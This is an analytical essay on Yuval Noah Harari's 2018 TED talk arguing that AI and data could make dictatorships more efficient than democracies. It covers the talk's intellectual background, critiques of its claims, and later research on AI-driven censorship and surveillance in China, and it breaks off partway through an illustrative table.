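# Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 TED talk on fascism, data and digital dictatorship

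## Where the argument came from: Harari's work up to April 2018

On 11 April 2018, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a talk called "Why fascism is so tempting — and how your data could power it" at the TED conference in Vancouver. He argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could make dictatorships more efficient than democracies, and that anyone with enough data about voters could learn to manipulate their feelings. The claim about efficiency reverses an old argument in economics. Harari had been working towards it for about three years, and in 2016 he was still making a different argument in print.

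Harari, born in 1976, is a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He trained as a medieval and military historian and wrote his Oxford doctorate on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers. *Sapiens*, a history of the human species that grew out of his undergraduate lectures, came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014, and made him famous. Its sequel about the future, *Homo Deus*, followed in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. By the end of 2018 his books had sold more than 20 million copies, according to a biography from Yalta European Strategy, which runs a political conference in Ukraine. He is neither an economist nor a computer scientist, and he borrowed the TED talk's underlying idea that an economy or a political system is, among other things, a way of processing information.

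### Hayek and the price of tin

The classic statement of that idea is *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), in which the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of the economy. He granted that if a single mind knew every resource and preference in a society, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But he objected that no such mind exists, and that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people in fragments that are incomplete and often contradict each other.

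Much of it is also the wrong sort of knowledge for an expert committee. Hayek called it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. A planner in the capital could learn such things only through statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details. The decision may depend on those details. They also change from day to day, so a plan based on last month's figures is already out of date.

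Hayek used tin to show how a market gets around the difficulty. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know about it directly shift their resources, and tin becomes more expensive. The higher price gives everyone else who uses tin a reason to use less, and they need no other information. Some turn to substitutes, which then become scarcer, so the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes and to all the goods that contain tin. Almost nobody involved knows what started it. Hayek thought it very significant that it makes no difference whether a mine closed or a factory opened. He called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people should move in the right direction "without an order being issued".

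He did not say that the adjustment is perfect, and he conceded that it works less well where prices are rigid. More importantly, he also conceded that one mind holding all the dispersed information might conceivably reach the same solution. By his own account, then, which system is more efficient depends mainly on which makes fuller use of the knowledge that people have. A change in technology could therefore alter the answer, and economists have recently been disputing whether AI is such a change. A company that records each customer's every purchase does not need to lump them together as a government statistician did in 1945. It is much less clear whether its records also capture what a shipper knows and has never told anyone.

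### Societies as data processors

Harari took up Hayek's argument in the last chapter of *Homo Deus*, which is about "Dataism", his name for the belief that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value is its contribution to data processing. Harari explained that a Dataist sees capitalism and communism as two ways of processing data. Capitalism distributes the processing among many people and firms, who each handle part of the information and make their own decisions, while communism centralises it, sending the information to one place where a few people decide.

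Most of Harari's examples concern bread. In a free market a bakery may charge $1,000 for a baguette, but few people will buy one. Investors who expect demand to rise will put money into firms that breed better wheat, and if one firm backs a mistaken theory, a competitor will succeed instead. To illustrate Soviet planning, he wrote that a ministry "might" fix the price of a loaf at two roubles and four kopeks, order a collective farm near Odessa to switch from wheat to chickens, and limit one Moscow bakery to 3.5 million loaves a day. He also told a story, which he called "probably apocryphal", about an aide to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. The aide toured London, saw no bread queues and asked to meet the person in charge of the city's bread supply, and his hosts told him that nobody was in charge of it.

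The case of Trofim Lysenko is real. He headed the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences and taught that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so wheat that had adapted to cold would have hardy offspring. The state imposed his theory on its laboratories, and Harari connected this, in a single sentence, with the country's later imports of American flour. The case is a good example of a bad system, but its fault differs from the one in the bread examples. The imaginary ministry has to handle more information than any office can. Lysenko was rejecting the dominant genetics of his day, so the better theory was already available, but the Soviet Union had no rival laboratory that was free to act on it. A faster computer might help the overloaded ministry, but it would not help scientists whom the government forbids to disagree.

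Harari quoted Hayek accurately, though he cut the sentence short, and then gave a rather different explanation of why markets work. In *Homo Deus* the stock exchange finds the right price because millions of people have access to all the relevant information, and London has bread because information "flows freely". Hayek, however, was impressed by how little the participants need to know. In his account most of the information stays with people like the shipper and the estate agent, and only the price moves. The difference matters for what came later, because if markets won by moving more data, a government with enough sensors and computers might overtake them. But sending more data to the capital would not obviously help if markets won because most of the data could stay where it was.

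Harari then extended the argument from economics to politics. Democracies, like markets, distribute information-gathering and decision-making across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them. He argued that capitalism won the Cold War because distributed processing works better, "at least in periods of accelerating technological changes", and not because capitalism was more ethical. Democracy gained the upper hand under the particular conditions of the late twentieth century, and centralised processing might do better under others. His one example was ancient Rome, where, he wrote, centralised processing worked better and power therefore passed from the Senate and the popular assemblies to an emperor. He didn't explain what Roman data processing consisted of, and a historian of Rome would probably want civil wars and armies in the explanation. The example is thin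 evidence, but it shows his reasoning that if conditions decided the contest once, new conditions could decide it again, and democracy "might decline and even disappear".

The book does not go as far as the TED talk. Harari expected elections and parliaments to struggle because technology was changing faster than they could respond, but he said this did not mean a return to twentieth-century dictatorships. Authoritarian governments seemed to him "equally overwhelmed" by the speed and volume of data. He compared even the American surveillance agencies, which had collected more data than any government in history, to a poker player who can see everyone's cards and still loses. If both kinds of government failed, he thought, something new would replace them, and it might be neither democratic nor authoritarian. He also relied on the theory much less than he would at TED, remarking that for his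 purposes it did not matter whether the Dataist view of markets was correct.

### Rehearsals in New York and Davos

Harari first presented the TED talk's material on nationalism in February 2017, a month after Donald Trump became US president and a week before *Homo Deus* appeared in America. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed him in New York as the organisation began a series of public conversations about the political upheaval (TED, 2017). Harari said that the old division between left and right was giving way to one between national and global. He praised patriotism for leading large numbers of strangers to care about one another. His example was the tribes along China's Yellow River, which could not control the floods alone but could build dams and canals once they had merged into one nation. But he said that every country now lived beside the same "cyber river", which no nation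 could regulate by itself.

He also drew most of the distinction that the TED talk would open with. He said people can be loyal to family, community, nation and humankind at once, and that trouble starts when someone insists on a single identity. In 2017 he attributed this insistence to the more extreme versions of nationalism; a year later he called it fascism. He was fairly calm about the danger, noting that Europeans had been killing each other by the millions a century earlier, whereas Britain's vote to leave the European Union had, as far as he remembered, cost one life. He wanted global governance, and thought the need for it outweighed almost everything else. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked what it would look like, Harari said it would most likely not be a democracy and might resemble ancient China more than modern Denmark, an odd answer given that he would soon be warning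 about centralised power. He did say that authority was shifting from people to algorithms, but his answers about nationalism did not discuss the contest between democratic and dictatorial data processing.

Later the same month, Harari discussed the manipulation of voters at an event hosted by Joanne Myers at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. In the transcript, titled *Homo Deus* after his book (Harari and Myers, 2017), he spoke of learning to "hack humans", by which he meant knowing people's feelings and weaknesses well enough to predict and manipulate them. He said an e-reader that tracked its owner's blood pressure and brain activity would show Amazon the emotional effect of every sentence. He also said Facebook could decide an American election if it wanted to. It would have to know which 100,000 people in Pennsylvania were undecided and what to tell each of them,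 and its users had handed over that data "in exchange for funny cat videos". He stressed that the case was hypothetical, and he offered no evidence that such messages would change enough votes.

Asked about repression, Harari came closer to the TED argument. He described Israel's control of the Palestinian territories as increasingly an "algorithmic occupation", in which few soldiers are needed because software searches drone footage and telephone calls for any break in a person's routine. He said governments could now oppress people more easily and cheaply than ever before, and he imagined North Koreans wearing bracelets that would register anger at a portrait of Kim Il-sung. This may be what led him away from the position in his book, where governments had more data than officials could make sense of, since software now did that work for them. But the example does not show that a dictatorship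 with cheap surveillance will also run an economy well, which the TED argument also required. Harari did not treat the outcome as fixed. He pointed out that North and South Korea had the same electricity but used it so differently that the contrast is visible from space.

By the following January, Harari had combined these ideas. The World Economic Forum's *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018) lists his speech of 24 January at its annual meeting in Davos, in a session with the journalist Gillian Tett. Danaylov recalled in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum* (2018) that Harari had the main stage, between the German chancellor and the French president. In the column *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (2018), the physicist Gleiser called the speech "riveting" and its picture of the future very gloomy but possible.

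The fullest account is TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018). Harari argued that land was once the most important asset, and control of it divided people into aristocrats and commoners. Machinery then took its place and divided people into capitalists and workers, and now the most important asset was data. The secret police of earlier centuries could not read people's minds because they lacked the computing power and the biological knowledge to interpret what was happening inside a body. With both, an algorithm could know people better than they knew themselves. Harari used himself as an example. He had taken years to realise that he was gay, and he expected that a company or a secret police force would soon be able to tell this about someone from their eye movements and blood pressure.

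He then made the claim that is missing from *Homo Deus*. Distributed processing had beaten centralised processing in the twentieth century, but AI and machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules, "might swing the pendulum in the opposite direction". If democracies could not adapt, people would live under "digital dictatorships", his phrase for rule by a government or small elite that holds most of the data and uses algorithms to watch and steer everyone else. In the speech as TechTalks reported it, he gave no reason for dropping the view that dictators were just as overwhelmed as everybody else. He also did not think that moving the data from companies to governments would solve the problem, since he did not trust governments with it either.

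The Davos speech already contained the sequence from land to machinery to data, the hacking of humans, the reversal in favour of centralisation and the warning against letting a few hands hold too much data. TechTalks' account of it does not mention fascism or nationalism. Harari's main worry at Davos was that an elite able to hack bodies and brains might go on to redesign them, splitting humanity into separate species. In the TED talk eleven weeks later, he replaced this biological concern with a political one.

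### Vancouver, 11 April 2018

*After the end of history* (2018), TED's notes on the session, describes the setting. The session's title alludes to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who used the phrase "end of history" for the moment after the Soviet collapse when, Anderson told the audience, people had expected democratic capitalism to take over the world. Five speakers were to discuss what might happen instead. Harari was in Tel Aviv, and the organisers projected him live onto the Vancouver stage as a digital figure. According to Yalta European Strategy, it was the first TED talk given in that form.

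Some of the other speakers were more optimistic about the same technology. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed that each citizen train a personal AI to vote on their behalf, which would give a machine the kind of knowledge about voters that Harari wanted people to guard. Poppy Crum, chief scientist at the audio company Dolby Laboratories, measured the carbon dioxide in the theatre to show when a clip from a horror film made the audience jump. She thought machines that could read feelings could help people care for each other, provided that rules for them came in time.

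The physicist Max Tegmark spoke about machines that would do everything better and more cheaply than humans. He said people could not count on learning from their mistakes with technology that powerful, because the first mistake might be the last. Harari did not discuss that danger in his talk, which covered only what people might do to one another with data. He had touched on it fourteen months earlier at the Carnegie Council, when an audience member asked who would control the algorithms. Harari answered that humans very likely would in the short term, but that in the longer term authority might pass "even from the elite to the algorithms".

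## What Harari argued at TED in April 2018

Harari spoke for fourteen minutes and then took questions from Chris Anderson for another four. The first half of the talk, *Why fascism is so tempting* (Harari, 2018), is about what fascism is and why it appeals to people, and the second half is about data. He opened by asking how many fascists were in the audience. He said it was difficult to tell because people had forgotten what fascism was, and either used the word as general abuse or confused it with nationalism.

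### Nationalism, fascism and the mirror

Harari defined nationalism as the belief that one's nation is unique and that one has special obligations towards it, and fascism as the belief that one's nation is supreme and that one has obligations to nothing else. Nationalists can also be loyal to a family, a profession, humankind, or truth and beauty, and Harari told the audience to accept that life is complicated when these loyalties conflict. He argued that fascists make it too easy for themselves by giving up every loyalty except the one to their nation. They then have no reason to refuse if told to sacrifice their families or kill millions of people for the nation. The nation's interests also become their only standard, so a film is good if it serves those interests, and children should be taught whatever serves them, whether or not it is true.

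The historian Robert Paxton had used similar words in *The Five Stages of Fascism* (1998), where he wrote that fascists' "only moral yardstick" is the prowess of the race, the nation or the community. Like Harari, he complained about loose use of the word, remarking that "everyone is someone's fascist".

Harari argued that warnings against fascism usually fail because they present it as a monster. He could never understand why anyone would follow film villains such as Voldemort and Darth Vader, who are ugly and mistreat even their own supporters. Christian artists knew better, he said, and usually made Satan "a gorgeous hunk". He compared fascism to a flattering mirror, in which people see themselves as part of the most beautiful and important thing in the world, their nation. Those who have learned only that fascism is ugly look in the mirror, see something beautiful and conclude that they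 can't be fascists. He said Germans saw this flattering picture in the 1930s, and that Russians or his fellow Israelis would see it too if they looked in such a mirror today.

Historical work supports this part of the talk. Paxton listed seven "mobilizing passions" of fascism, one of which is a sense of belonging in which the group's grandeur raises its members' self-esteem. He also warned against trying to recognise fascists by their clothes. George Orwell expected in 1936 that successful English fascists would dress more soberly than German ones, and Paxton thought Oswald Mosley's followers failed partly because of their exotic black shirts.

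Besides flattery, Paxton described the belief that one's own group is a victim, which justifies any action against its enemies, and the dread that the group is in decline. The British scholar Roger Griffin put decline and recovery at the centre of his definition. In the wording Woodbridge quotes, he called fascism an ideology whose mythic core is "a palingenetic form of populist ultra-nationalism". "Palingenetic" means concerned with rebirth, which implies that the nation has declined. Harari's mirror metaphor leaves out this sense of injury, although he did mention fear and hate later in the talk.

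His definition is also entirely about what a person believes, whereas Paxton thought historians learn more from what fascists do and who helps them. Paxton compared farm workers' strikes in several countries. In Italy's Po Valley in 1920 and 1921, the state seemed unable to keep order, and Mussolini's blackshirts broke the strikes, which began their movement's rise to power. In northern France in 1936 and 1937, a movement called the Greenshirts was ready to do the same, but the gendarmes put down the strikes, so the landowners did not need the Greenshirts, who remained marginal. Paxton thought the available allies and the strength of the state mattered much more than differences in what the movements said. Harari's mirror may explain why people join a fascist movement, but not why only some movements win power.

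The work of Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, is harder to reconcile with the talk. In his reading list on TED's page for the talk, Harari nevertheless calls her 1951 study one of the best starting points for understanding fascism. Her main subject was totalitarianism, a word she applied only to the regimes of Hitler and Stalin, and not to Fascist Italy, according to Margaret Canovan in *The Cambridge Companion to Hannah Arendt* (Villa, 2000). In Canovan's account, Arendt thought these regimes combined terror with an ideology that claimed to explain all of history, and drew their followers from people whose world had collapsed through war, inflation and unemployment. Such people may accept an insane ideology because it is at least consistent, whereas Harari's talk emphasizes fascism's flattery.

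Arendt also wrote that the Nazis despised the narrowness of nationalism. In her account, they aimed their nationalist propaganda at sympathisers and taught convinced members that the movement mattered more than any state. If she was right, Harari's definition fits the sympathisers better than the convinced members.

### Sweden, Japan and Congo

Harari defended the milder forms of nationalism, saying that without nationalism people would probably be living in "tribal chaos". He cited Sweden, Switzerland and Japan as peaceful, prosperous countries with a very strong sense of nationalism, and said that countries without one, such as Congo, Somalia and Afghanistan, tend to be violent and poor.

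He did not say how he had measured nationalism, and on the usual measure Japan is a poor example. The economists Ahlerup and Hansson (2008), in *Nationalism and Government Effectiveness*, used surveys from 79 countries that asked people to rate their pride in their nationality from 1 ("not at all proud") to 4 ("very proud"). Japan was among the five least proud countries, along with Germany, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Russia. The proudest included Egypt, Venezuela and Iran. Ahlerup and Hansson then compared pride with a World Bank rating of how well each government makes and carries out policy. The ratings rose with pride up to a point and then fell. They estimated that the best level was slightly above 3 ("quite proud"), while the average country scored 3.4. In a later version, *Nationalism and government effectiveness* (2011), they concluded that most countries have more nationalism than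 is optimal. They reasoned that people with no attachment to a nation will not accept its government's authority, while very proud people undervalue good ideas from abroad.

Pride is only a proxy for the care for millions of strangers that Harari had in mind. A Japanese person may give a modest answer to a survey and still pay taxes willingly. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against his choice of example than against his idea.

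Even where national feeling and good government occur together, either might have caused the other. The best evidence for Harari's view is the economist Edward Miguel's comparison of Kenya and Tanzania, which Ahlerup and Hansson summarise. The two countries have similar geography and colonial histories. Tanzania's president Julius Nyerere played down ethnic loyalties and promoted a common identity, while Kenya's leaders repeatedly set ethnic groups against each other. Miguel found that rural communities in Tanzania were quite successful at raising money for schools and wells, while those in Kenya usually failed. Since the countries started from similar positions, Tanzania's nation-building probably caused part of the difference.

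In Congo, much of the influence seems to run the other way. According to *Zaire (The Congo)*, the colonial state sorted people into fixed ethnic categories and confined them to ethnic territories, and the later wars entrenched those identities. The Congolese may also have national feeling. The International Reporting Project's *68 Million Congolese Can't Be Wrong* describes their pride in the country's natural riches and says the dictator Mobutu is often credited with deepening their sense of nationhood.

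There are signs of reverse causation in the successful countries too. WABC Radio reported that when Pew Research Center asked 33,486 people in 25 countries what made them proud of their country, 53% of Swedes named their political system. In Japan, 18% emphasised peace and safety, according to Monocle's *What is national pride*. These people are proud partly because their countries already work well. Causation probably runs in both directions, and six countries picked for their contrast cannot show how strong it is in each.

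### Land, machines and data

Harari said that fascism and dictatorship might come back, but in a form suited to this century's technology rather than as a repeat of the 1930s. At Davos he had used the sequence of land, machines and data to explain how societies divide into classes. At TED he used it to define dictatorship. In ancient times, dictatorship meant that one ruler or a small oligarchy owned all the land. Later it meant that a government or a small elite held too many of the machines, and now it means that either holds too much of the data.

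This definition is unusual because it leaves out elections, courts and police. It suits the Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories, better than Nazi Germany. Most German business leaders thrived on rearmament under the Nazis, according to Paxton, and Hitler became a dictator without first taking the machines away from their owners. Unlike land, data can be copied, so a government that has everyone's records has not necessarily stopped anyone else from having them. Harari never said how much data would be "too much", or whether a dictator would need to be the only one who had it.

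### The efficiency argument

The greatest danger to liberal democracy, Harari said, was that information technology "will make dictatorships more efficient than democracies". His reasoning, which develops the history of data processing in *Homo Deus*, has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Democratic and capitalist countries won the twentieth century's contests with fascism and communism because democracies handled information better and made better decisions.
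2. It was better because the technology of the time made it inefficient to gather too much data and power in one place.
3. No law of nature makes centralised data processing always less efficient than distributed data processing.
4. AI and machine learning might make it feasible to process enormous amounts of information efficiently in one place, and to take all the decisions there.
5. If that happens, centralised data processing will be more efficient than distributed data processing.

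Conclusion: the attempt to concentrate all information in one place, which was the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, will become their greatest advantage.

Harari said that AI "might" make central processing feasible, then used "will" for everything that followed. Because his conclusion depends on that "might", he showed at most that dictatorships could become more efficient. He presented this as a danger but gave no date or probability, so his argument supports a warning but not a forecast.

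Harari's claim that no law of nature favours distributed processing is the safest of the five. His reading list on TED's page includes two histories of information technology by the legal scholar Tim Wu, which he said show a "never-ending struggle" between centralised and diffused systems. If the advantage has shifted before, it could shift again, but by the same reasoning a lead for centralised systems might not last.

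The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the fifth. Even if AI lets a ministry process far more information than before, companies, newspapers, courts and town councils can use AI too, so distributed processing may improve just as much. Harari needed to add that AI helps more when all the data is in one place. This is plausible, because software that learns from examples often does better with more of them, but he didn't argue for it in the talk.

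He also assumed that the central decisions would be good ones, but his own reading list includes a reason for doubt. He recommended Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on algorithms that decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence, and commented that their biases often do more harm than human prejudice. People turned down by one bank's biased program may still get a loan from another bank. If one system made all the decisions, they would have nowhere else to apply, and nobody could compare its results with a rival's.

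Harari's opening premise explains the outcome of the twentieth century by one cause. It is least convincing for the defeat of fascism, since the Soviet Union, a highly centralised dictatorship, was on the winning side. Arendt warned that a single cause can hardly ever explain general trends satisfactorily. Her 1966 preface also contains evidence about Soviet data, taken from Communist Party records in the Smolensk region. Under Stalin, figures on harvests and crime that contradicted the official story counted as "non-facts". Instead of collecting the true numbers from the provinces, Moscow published invented ones in *Pravda* and other official publications, and each district learned its own statistics from them. Better computers would not have helped a government that refused to gather the data. If such refusals, or military alliances, decided much of the contest, AI would remove only one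 of the dictators' disadvantages.

Harari did not say what dictatorships would be efficient at. When he spoke of processing data and making decisions, he seemed to mean running a country well, including economic growth. But a ruler may care more about staying in power. TED adds control as a second aim, which Harari's sentence does not mention. Its description of the talk, on the subtitling page for *Why fascism is so tempting*, says that technology will make dictatorships "more efficient and capable of control".

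A dictator can tighten control while badly damaging the economy. According to Arendt, the flood of denunciations during Stalin's Great Purge was as disastrous for the country's economic and social well-being as it was effective in strengthening the ruler. If AI made only control more efficient, dictators would be harder to overthrow but would not necessarily outperform democracies, and Harari would have no reason to expect a reversal of the Cold War's outcome.

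### Elections as a matter of feelings

Harari came close to making this distinction when he discussed manipulation. He said a dictator "may not be able to provide me with good health care" but could make him love the dictator and hate the opposition. Such a ruler could govern badly and still stay in power. The 

algorithms Harari had warned of at Davos would combine computing with biology, letting a government know people better than they know themselves, predict their decisions and manipulate their emotions. Harari argued that democracy would be especially vulnerable because it rests on feelings rather than rationality. In elections and referendums, he said, voters are really asked how they feel, not what they think. He warned that anyone who could manipulate those feelings effectively would turn democracy into "an emotional puppet show".

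Harari moved from predicting feelings to changing them without explaining how one would make the other possible. A few minutes later he made the more modest claim that the enemies of democracy were already stirring up fear, hate and vanity to polarise societies, using a method that Silicon Valley had pioneered to sell products. He said they could not create such feelings "out of nothing" and had to find weaknesses that people already had. This requires only something like targeted advertising, not biological sensors, and is much less than making someone love a dictator. He named no election, country or company as an example of either claim.

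Harari's account of voting is also too simple. People may vote on a feeling about the government, but that feeling often depends partly on whether they have a job or a doctor. The French historian Marc Bloch, writing for the Resistance in 1943, drew a distinction that Harari did not. In a passage Paxton quotes, Bloch contrasted a tribe bound to its leader by collective passion with a republic, a community governed by laws. If Bloch was right, a democracy has some protection against manipulated feelings, because even a government that people love must obey the courts and face another election.

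### Advice for engineers and everyone else

Harari's advice followed from his question of who controls the data. He asked engineers to prevent too much data from ending up in too few hands, and to make distributed data processing at least as efficient as centralised processing. If engineers achieved the second goal, dictators would gain no advantage from centralising data. But the two requests might conflict. If AI does work better when all the data is in one place, a country that keeps its data dispersed will be less efficient than a dictatorship that gathers everything. To meet both requests, engineers would have to find a way to learn from dispersed data without collecting it. Harari did not mention any such method, or any limit on how much data one organisation should hold.

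Harari told everyone else to learn their own weaknesses, so that the enemies of democracy could not use them as weapons. He compared fascism to a flattering mirror, and said that people who know themselves well will not be fooled by it and should break it. This is sensible advice against propaganda that plays on existing vanity. It offers little protection against an algorithm that, by Harari's own description, would know people better than they know themselves. He also did not say how to acquire this self-knowledge.

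The talk contains no separate advice for legislators, judges or voters acting together, though they could presumably do more about the ownership of data than an individual engineer could. Paxton's French case suggests what such advice might have added. The Greenshirts had no role because of the state's authority and the strength of the established farmers' organisations, not because of individual farmers' self-knowledge.

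### Anderson's questions

Anderson began by separating two dangers that Harari had presented together: a seductive form of fascism, and dictatorships that control all the data but "may not exactly be fascistic". These are quite different by Harari's definitions, which treat fascism as a belief about loyalty and dictatorship today as a concentration of data. A ruler who held everyone's data could use it on behalf of a religion, a party or a family business, and might prefer citizens who stay at home to the excited crowds that fascist movements recruit. Fascism can also exist without machine learning, as it did in the 1930s.

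Harari connected the two halves of the talk through vanity. He argued that fascism exploits people's wish to seem more beautiful than they are, and that someone with enough data could find out what each person is vain about and flatter them accordingly. This is how data "could power" fascism, as the title puts it. But the link depends only on manipulation. His argument that AI makes it more efficient to process data centrally does not depend on whether anyone is tempted by fascism.

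Anderson then asked about large companies that hold everyone's data. Harari answered that they hardly differ from governments, because whoever really controls the data "is our real government". Anderson objected that customers can leave a company that no longer serves them and make room for a competitor, which seems easier than overthrowing a government that controls everything. Harari admitted that "we are not there yet", but argued that a company able to manipulate people's deepest desires would convince them that they were following their authentic selves, so they would see no reason to leave. In theory they could rise against the company, as they could against a dictatorship, but he thought it extremely difficult in practice.

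Anderson's argument was the stronger one for 2018, since no company had the power that Harari described and companies cannot imprison their critics. But his answer assumes that customers can switch to a competitor. Harari's reply works only if the strong form of manipulation is possible. It also fits poorly with his own theory, in which a market of many firms is the model of distributed data processing. Even when several rival companies each hold a great deal of data, it is still far from being concentrated in one company.

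When asked whether political upheaval had changed the predictions in *Homo Deus*, Harari said it made them more likely to come true, and sooner. He argued that people in a crisis accept risks they would otherwise refuse, as they had in the two world wars, and he saw "more and more crazy people" in charge of countries that might rush into genetic engineering. But he was fairly calm when Anderson asked how things would look in thirty years. He said humanity had overcome all its previous crises, and liberal democracy had looked much worse off in 1938 and 1968. He called the troubles of 2018 "just a small crisis", but said that as a historian he knew never to underestimate human stupidity.

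## Reception and the dispute over whether AI favours dictatorship, 2018 to 2026

TED put the talk online in May 2018, and NPR broadcast a twelve-minute interview about it. WBUR's *Yuval Noah Harari* carries the interview with the subtitle "Could Big Data Destroy Liberal Democracy?". By the autumn Harari had published a fuller version of the argument in his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* and in an Atlantic essay adapted from it, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018). His best-known critics responded to the book or the essay rather than the talk. This matters because the essay, unlike the talk, gives a reason why AI would favour centralised systems.

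### A billion people in one database

Harari's reason was that machine learning works better with more information to analyse. A country that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will, he wrote, get much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial information on a million. In medicine, he argued, a government that made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records would gain an "immense advantage" in genetics over societies that keep such data private.

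His comparison changes both the number of people and the amount known about each. The number alone often matters less than it seems to. The random error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a thousand times as many people make it only about 32 times smaller, and with a million people it is usually tiny already. Extra records help far more with rare things. If a disease affects one person in a million, a database of a million people contains about one patient, while a database of a billion contains about a thousand. But extra records don't correct an error that everybody shares, such as when people all have the same reason to lie. A country can also have databases of this size without a dictator. Facebook, an American company, already had more than two billion users in 2018.

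Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates reviewed *21 Lessons* for the New York Times that September. He doubted that data would replace land and machinery as the most important asset. He thought land would still matter enormously as the world's population approached 10 billion. He also expected information about growing food or producing energy to become so widely available that the advantage would lie in knowing how to use it. He complained that Harari treated all data alike, although different organisations collect people's shopping and medical histories, for different purposes and under different safeguards.

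Gates's complaint about kinds of data helps explain the dispute that followed. A person's genome doesn't depend on their opinion of the government, but what they post online may. Harari took his best example from the first kind of data, while his critics have mostly written about the second. The dispute has also involved different meanings of "efficient". AI might help rulers repress their opponents, govern well, or make their economies grow faster than those of democracies, and the evidence is not the same for all three.

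### Governing well

The political scientist Henry Farrell sketched an opposing view in a blog post in 2019 and developed it with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace in Foreign Affairs in 2022. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) said that irritation with Harari's Atlantic essay had been his own reason for writing, and that he regularly assigns the essay to students because it collects so many common misperceptions in one place.

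Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that a dictatorship's main difficulty is getting honest data, a political problem that better software won't solve. An official whose career depends on a figure has a reason to falsify it, and the false figure may then be used to train a program. Errors can also reinforce themselves. If a program sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the program then sends even more. In a democracy, journalists, researchers and opposition politicians can expose such mistakes. Few people can safely do that under a dictatorship, so the three expected these errors to be more common and much worse there.

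Dictators know that they are badly informed. Farrell mentioned that some quietly run opinion polls whose results only officials see, or set up petition systems, to learn what the public thinks without letting the public find out. He also acknowledged the limits of what the Foreign Affairs article had shown, calling its arguments "plausibility claims".

During the pandemic, China's health-code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from travelling to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) cites the case to show that officials can use a digital system for their own convenience. Changing the codes also gave false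 data to anyone in Beijing who used them to follow the epidemic.

This objection is much weaker for data that nobody has to report honestly, such as genomes, satellite images and electronic payments. It also doesn't show that AI leaves dictators worse informed than before. A government with flawed software may still know far more than Stalin's did. But Harari predicted that centralised systems might overtake distributed ones, which would require more than a modest improvement on Stalin's government.

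### Censors and self-censorship

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested a similar idea on Chinese censorship. People who fear punishment practise preference falsification, saying in public what is safe instead of what they believe. Their posts therefore contain few examples of the speech that a censor wants software to recognise, and the software can learn less as repression increases. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 abstract, quoted that year in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* He renamed it the "authoritarian data problem" in the newest version of the paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, which he presented in 2025.

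In Farrell's account of the study, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company actually used. He found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was larger during political crises, when people start to say what they really think and the government most needs to stop them. Training the AI on more censored posts barely improved its accuracy. Training it on posts about similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese government could not censor them, improved its accuracy significantly.

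Yang drew the ironic conclusion that the free world helps dictators censor. In an earlier article, *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, he and a co-author pointed out that data also flows the other way, so censorship and propaganda in one country can influence AI developed in another.

The foreign data is only a partial remedy. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, pointed out that Chinese users rely on puns, homophones and other coded language that may not resemble anything on Western platforms. In academic simulations, he added, outside data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Chinese platforms therefore still employ people to judge ambiguous cases after software has done the first scan. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, advised Chinese people who post abroad to write plainly to avoid giving censors examples of coded speech.

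Farrell thought Yang's results undermined Harari's thesis, but they bear on only part of it. Yang measured how well software recognises sensitive posts, which is little evidence of how well a government could run hospitals or an economy. A commenter on Farrell's post questioned whether China's leaders need to know accurately what the public thinks, given that the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of local officials and informants.

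Censorship can also work without being very accurate. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law described a man who sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat. The colleague never received it, and another user who tried the same phrase found it blocked too. Such blocking needs no sophisticated software. According to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, platforms generally censor automatically using keyword lists, and a person can add a new phrase as soon as it becomes embarrassing.

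*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian research institute ASPI, documented the use of large language models in China to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The government encourages private companies to develop such tools, and *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analysed one censorship system that a leading Chinese company sells. Language models might reduce the problem that Yang found, because developers often train them on text from many countries, including the kind of uncensored material he had to add. They would still have trouble with newly invented code words.

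### Looking for protesters before they protest

Predicting who will cause trouble is harder than deleting a message. A program can give every citizen a risk score, but someone has to choose the score at which the police will act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". With a low threshold, the police catch more of the regime's real opponents but also harass many innocent people.

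An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region of 10 million are planning a protest, and that the police can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Planners found | Planners missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of planners, wrongly flags 1% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
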